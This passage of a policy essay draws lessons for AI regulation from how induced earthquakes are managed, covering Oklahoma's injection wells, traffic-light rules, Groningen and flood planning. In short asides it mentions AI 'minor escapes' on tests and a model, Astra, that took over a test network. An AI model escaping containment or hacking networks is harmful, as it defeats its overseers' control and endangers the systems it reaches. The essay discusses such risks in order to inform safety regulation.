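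By 2021 the yearly count had fallen to 29. The plugs seem to have helped a great deal, since researchers estimated that the 2024 earthquake rate would have been about 4.4 times higher without them, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Plugged Wells and Reduced Injection Lower Induced Earthquake Rates in Oklahoma*. The effect of the injection limits is harder to measure because falling oil prices had cut injection before the rules took full effect, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Study links water injection, induced seismicity in Central and Northwest Oklahoma* notes. Murray and colleagues, one of whom worked for the regulator, credit the state's response but concede that nobody can separate its effect from that of the oil market. *Growth and stabilization of induced seismicity rates during long-term, low-pressure fluid injection* adds that earthquake rates often level off whether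 or not anyone intervenes.

For AI, Oklahoma's experience suggests that restricting only the developer that had an incident will not be enough if others are adding to the same hazard. It also suggests that harm may continue after a slowdown, since people will keep finding new uses for models already released.

### Forecasts for a single year

Ordinary hazard maps cover the next 50 years, roughly the life of a building. That was unsuitable for Oklahoma, where the earthquake rate depended on what oil companies and regulators did. USGS (2016) therefore published a one-year forecast. Committees that write building codes were unsure whether to use it, partly because the hazard could change faster than they could revise a code.

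The first forecast gave parts of Oklahoma and Kansas a 5 to 12 per cent chance of damaging shaking in 2016, similar to parts of California. According to USGS's *2018 One-Year Model*, all the earthquakes of magnitude 4 or larger in the Oklahoma-Kansas area in 2016 struck inside the forecast's zone of highest hazard. But north Texas and north Arkansas, which USGS had also marked as dangerous, had no earthquakes of magnitude 2.7 or larger.

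USGS had forecast earthquakes mostly by projecting recent rates forward. *Physics-based forecasting of man-made earthquake hazards in Oklahoma and Kansas* (Langenbruch, Weingarten and Zoback, 2018) argued for starting from the cause, injection. Its model calculated how injection would raise underground pressure, then how many earthquakes the pressure would set off. Assuming constant injection, it forecast about 190 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more in 2018, 130 in 2019 and 100 in 2020. Oklahoma had 195, 65 and 39. The comparison is rough because the model also covered southern Kansas, but its forecast seems to have been close in 2018 and too high in the next two years.

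An AI forecast could also start from the cause of harm, in this case the amount of computing. Developers know how much computing they plan to use next year, whereas past incidents reflect older models. But they have no formula for estimating harm from that amount.

### Traffic-light rules

A traffic-light rule adjusts an activity, such as injecting fluid underground, according to the tremors it causes. The operator carries on while the tremors stay below a set level (green), reduces the pressure or flow above that level (yellow), and stops above a higher level (red). Bommer explains that the rule works only if small tremors come before a large one and cutting injection keeps the tremors from growing further.

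Both assumptions can fail. In each of these projects, the largest earthquake came after injection had stopped.

| Project | What the operator did | Largest earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| Berlín, El Salvador, 2003 (geothermal) | Injected without triggering the rule | 4.4, two weeks after an injection phase ended |
| Basel, Switzerland, 2006 (geothermal) | Reduced the flow, then stopped after a magnitude 2.6 | 3.4, after stopping |
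| Castor, Spain, 2013 (gas storage) | Reduced the flow, with no formal rule | 4.2, two weeks after the last injection |
| Preston New Road, England, 2019 (fracturing) | Stopped work at magnitude 0.5 or above | 2.9, about 60 hours after the last injection |

Underground pressure keeps spreading after the pumps stop. In Basel the operator followed the rule, but insurers still paid more than $9 million and the city ended the project. Bommer, who advised the project, found no evidence of damage worse than hairline cracks. A far more serious earthquake, with a magnitude of about 5.5, struck Pohang in South Korea in November 2017, about two months after the last injection at a geothermal site. It injured more than 100 people.

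Ordinary operations have a better record than these notorious cases. Bommer and a colleague studied 35 fracturing operations with traffic-light rules. In three quarters of them, the largest earthquake happened during injection. In the rest, the largest earthquake after injection exceeded the largest one during it by at most 1.6 units of magnitude. Sudden jumps during a sequence were usually one unit or less, but the largest was about 2.5. Schultz, Ellsworth and Beroza (2022), in *Statistical bounds on how induced seismicity stops*, examined about 80 cases and found that, on average, 77 per cent of the earthquakes happened during injection.

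The red light therefore has to be well below the level that causes damage. If a regulator wants to avoid a magnitude 4.5 earthquake and allows for a jump of two units, the operator should stop at 2.5. But a very low limit causes other problems. England's limit of 0.5 was far below what people can feel, so the operator at Preston New Road had to keep stopping for harmless tremors. Bommer, who had advised the regulator and argued for a higher limit, thinks the constant news of stoppages alarmed the public. The limit also didn't prevent the magnitude 2.9 earthquake, after which the government halted fracturing.

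Experts have become somewhat more positive about traffic-light rules for induced earthquakes. *A risk-mitigation approach to the management of induced seismicity* (2015) reported that no traffic-light system had yet limited the impact of these earthquakes in practice. *Shale-Gas-Related Induced Seismicity* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that current measures can reduce the risk if monitoring is sensitive and continues after injection, and if limits suit the local geology. However, *Discriminating between natural and anthropogenic earthquakes* argues that the rules work only early on, because reducing the flow at the well has less effect once the pressure has spread.

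For AI, the equivalent of tremors could be minor escapes or partial successes on dangerous tests. AI capabilities can jump too, as when Astra repeatedly took over a test network that Sol had never beaten. Pausing training can also come too late, because it doesn't affect models already in use.

### The Groningen gas field

Bommer knows of no traffic-light rule for extracting gas, as opposed to injecting fluid. Pressure in a gas field changes slowly over a large area, so operators would have to wait a long time to see the effect of cutting production.

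Groningen, in the north of the Netherlands, has Europe's largest gas field. Extraction has caused small earthquakes there since about 1991. In August 2012 a magnitude 3.6 earthquake damaged many houses, which were not designed for earthquakes. In January 2013 the state mining inspectorate advised cutting production as quickly as realistically possible. The government commissioned more research first, and production that year rose to about 54 billion cubic metres. Later governments imposed deep cuts, and regular production ended in October 2023. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that year that the state and the gas companies had neglected residents' interests in favour of revenue.

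Bommer, who worked on the case, draws almost the opposite lesson. Bommer argues that engineers could have managed the risk by strengthening the weakest houses, but that political campaigns to close the field prevented them from showing it. Strengthening was a good long-term remedy but would have taken years, whereas the government could have cut production almost at once. A temporary cut would also have been easy to reverse, since the gas would have stayed in the ground for later sale. The state's income from the gas gave it a reason to delay a cut, and AI developers have a similar reason to keep training while they investigate.

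### Floods and a steadily rising hazard

Climate change keeps raising the flood hazard that engineers design for. Suppose the sea has a 1 in 1,000 chance of overtopping a wall this year, and the chance doubles with every 10 centimetres of sea-level rise. If the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, the chance will reach 1 in 125 after 60 years, even if no flood has prompted anyone to revise the standard.

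Good flood plans rely on measurements and forecasts. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which covers London, sets out different defences for different rates of sea-level rise, and planners use regular monitoring to decide when to build them. Its first full review brought forward the date for raising defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. This is a better model for AI than waiting for an incident, although AI standard-setters don't have decades to respond, as flood planners do.

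### What other industries' standards suggest

Narayanan and colleagues held workshops in 2022 on standards in banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green building and medical devices. They concluded that agencies should retest AI systems as those systems change, and test more strictly where the risk is greater. Cybersecurity is probably the closest match to AI because attackers in that field also adapt. The lesson from cybersecurity was to update standards in small steps as threats change.

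Workplace safety was more of a cautionary example, because a new federal rule in the United States goes through seven stages and can take 10 to 12 years. To address the problem of private records, the group suggested that professional organisations collect anonymised reports of AI risks. These conclusions come from expert discussions, which are weaker evidence than before-and-after measurements like those from Oklahoma's wells.

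### If the first disaster is irreversible

People died at Northridge, Kobe and Christchurch before engineers corrected the rules, but each city could rebuild and try again. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error cannot work for disasters that would destroy humanity or permanently cripple it, because there would be no second attempt. If advanced AI could cause such a disaster, waiting for incidents is the wrong method, however quickly regulators respond afterwards. Bommasani and colleagues accept that AI could cause irreversible harm, but note that experts disagree about how likely this is.

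One reply is that people can learn from near misses and tests instead of waiting for disasters. OpenAI changed its rules in response to the Hugging Face break-in, which injured no one, and tests revealed Astra's hacking ability before its release. Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to use simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing (trying to make a system fail) as well as evidence of actual harm.

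How reassuring this is depends on how many near misses come before an irreversible incident. Suppose each serious incident has a 1 per cent chance of being irreversible. The chance of getting at least ten warnings first is then 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent. If each has a 20 per cent chance, it falls to 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. Seismologists can estimate the ratio of large earthquakes to small ones from thousands of small earthquakes, but nobody can estimate the equivalent ratio for AI, and each more capable model may change it.

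The precautionary principle is to limit or avoid an action with uncertain, far-reaching effects until people know more. Bommer rejects it for human-caused earthquakes because engineers understand them well enough to calculate the risk, and needless caution does harm. For example, after earthquakes killed 27 people in northern Italy in 2012, a commission said that an oil field might have triggered them, and the region banned drilling. Later studies concluded that the earthquakes were natural. But Bommer accepts that precaution may often be justified for new technologies with far-reaching consequences, and AI fits that description much better than injecting water underground does.

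Near misses are a reasonable guide to dangers that usually show up first as smaller failures, as much hacking does, but a poor guide to a danger whose first serious case could be irreversible, especially if testers cannot safely reproduce it. For that kind of danger, developers should have to provide evidence of safety before they build or release a model, even though this will sometimes hold back a harmless model.
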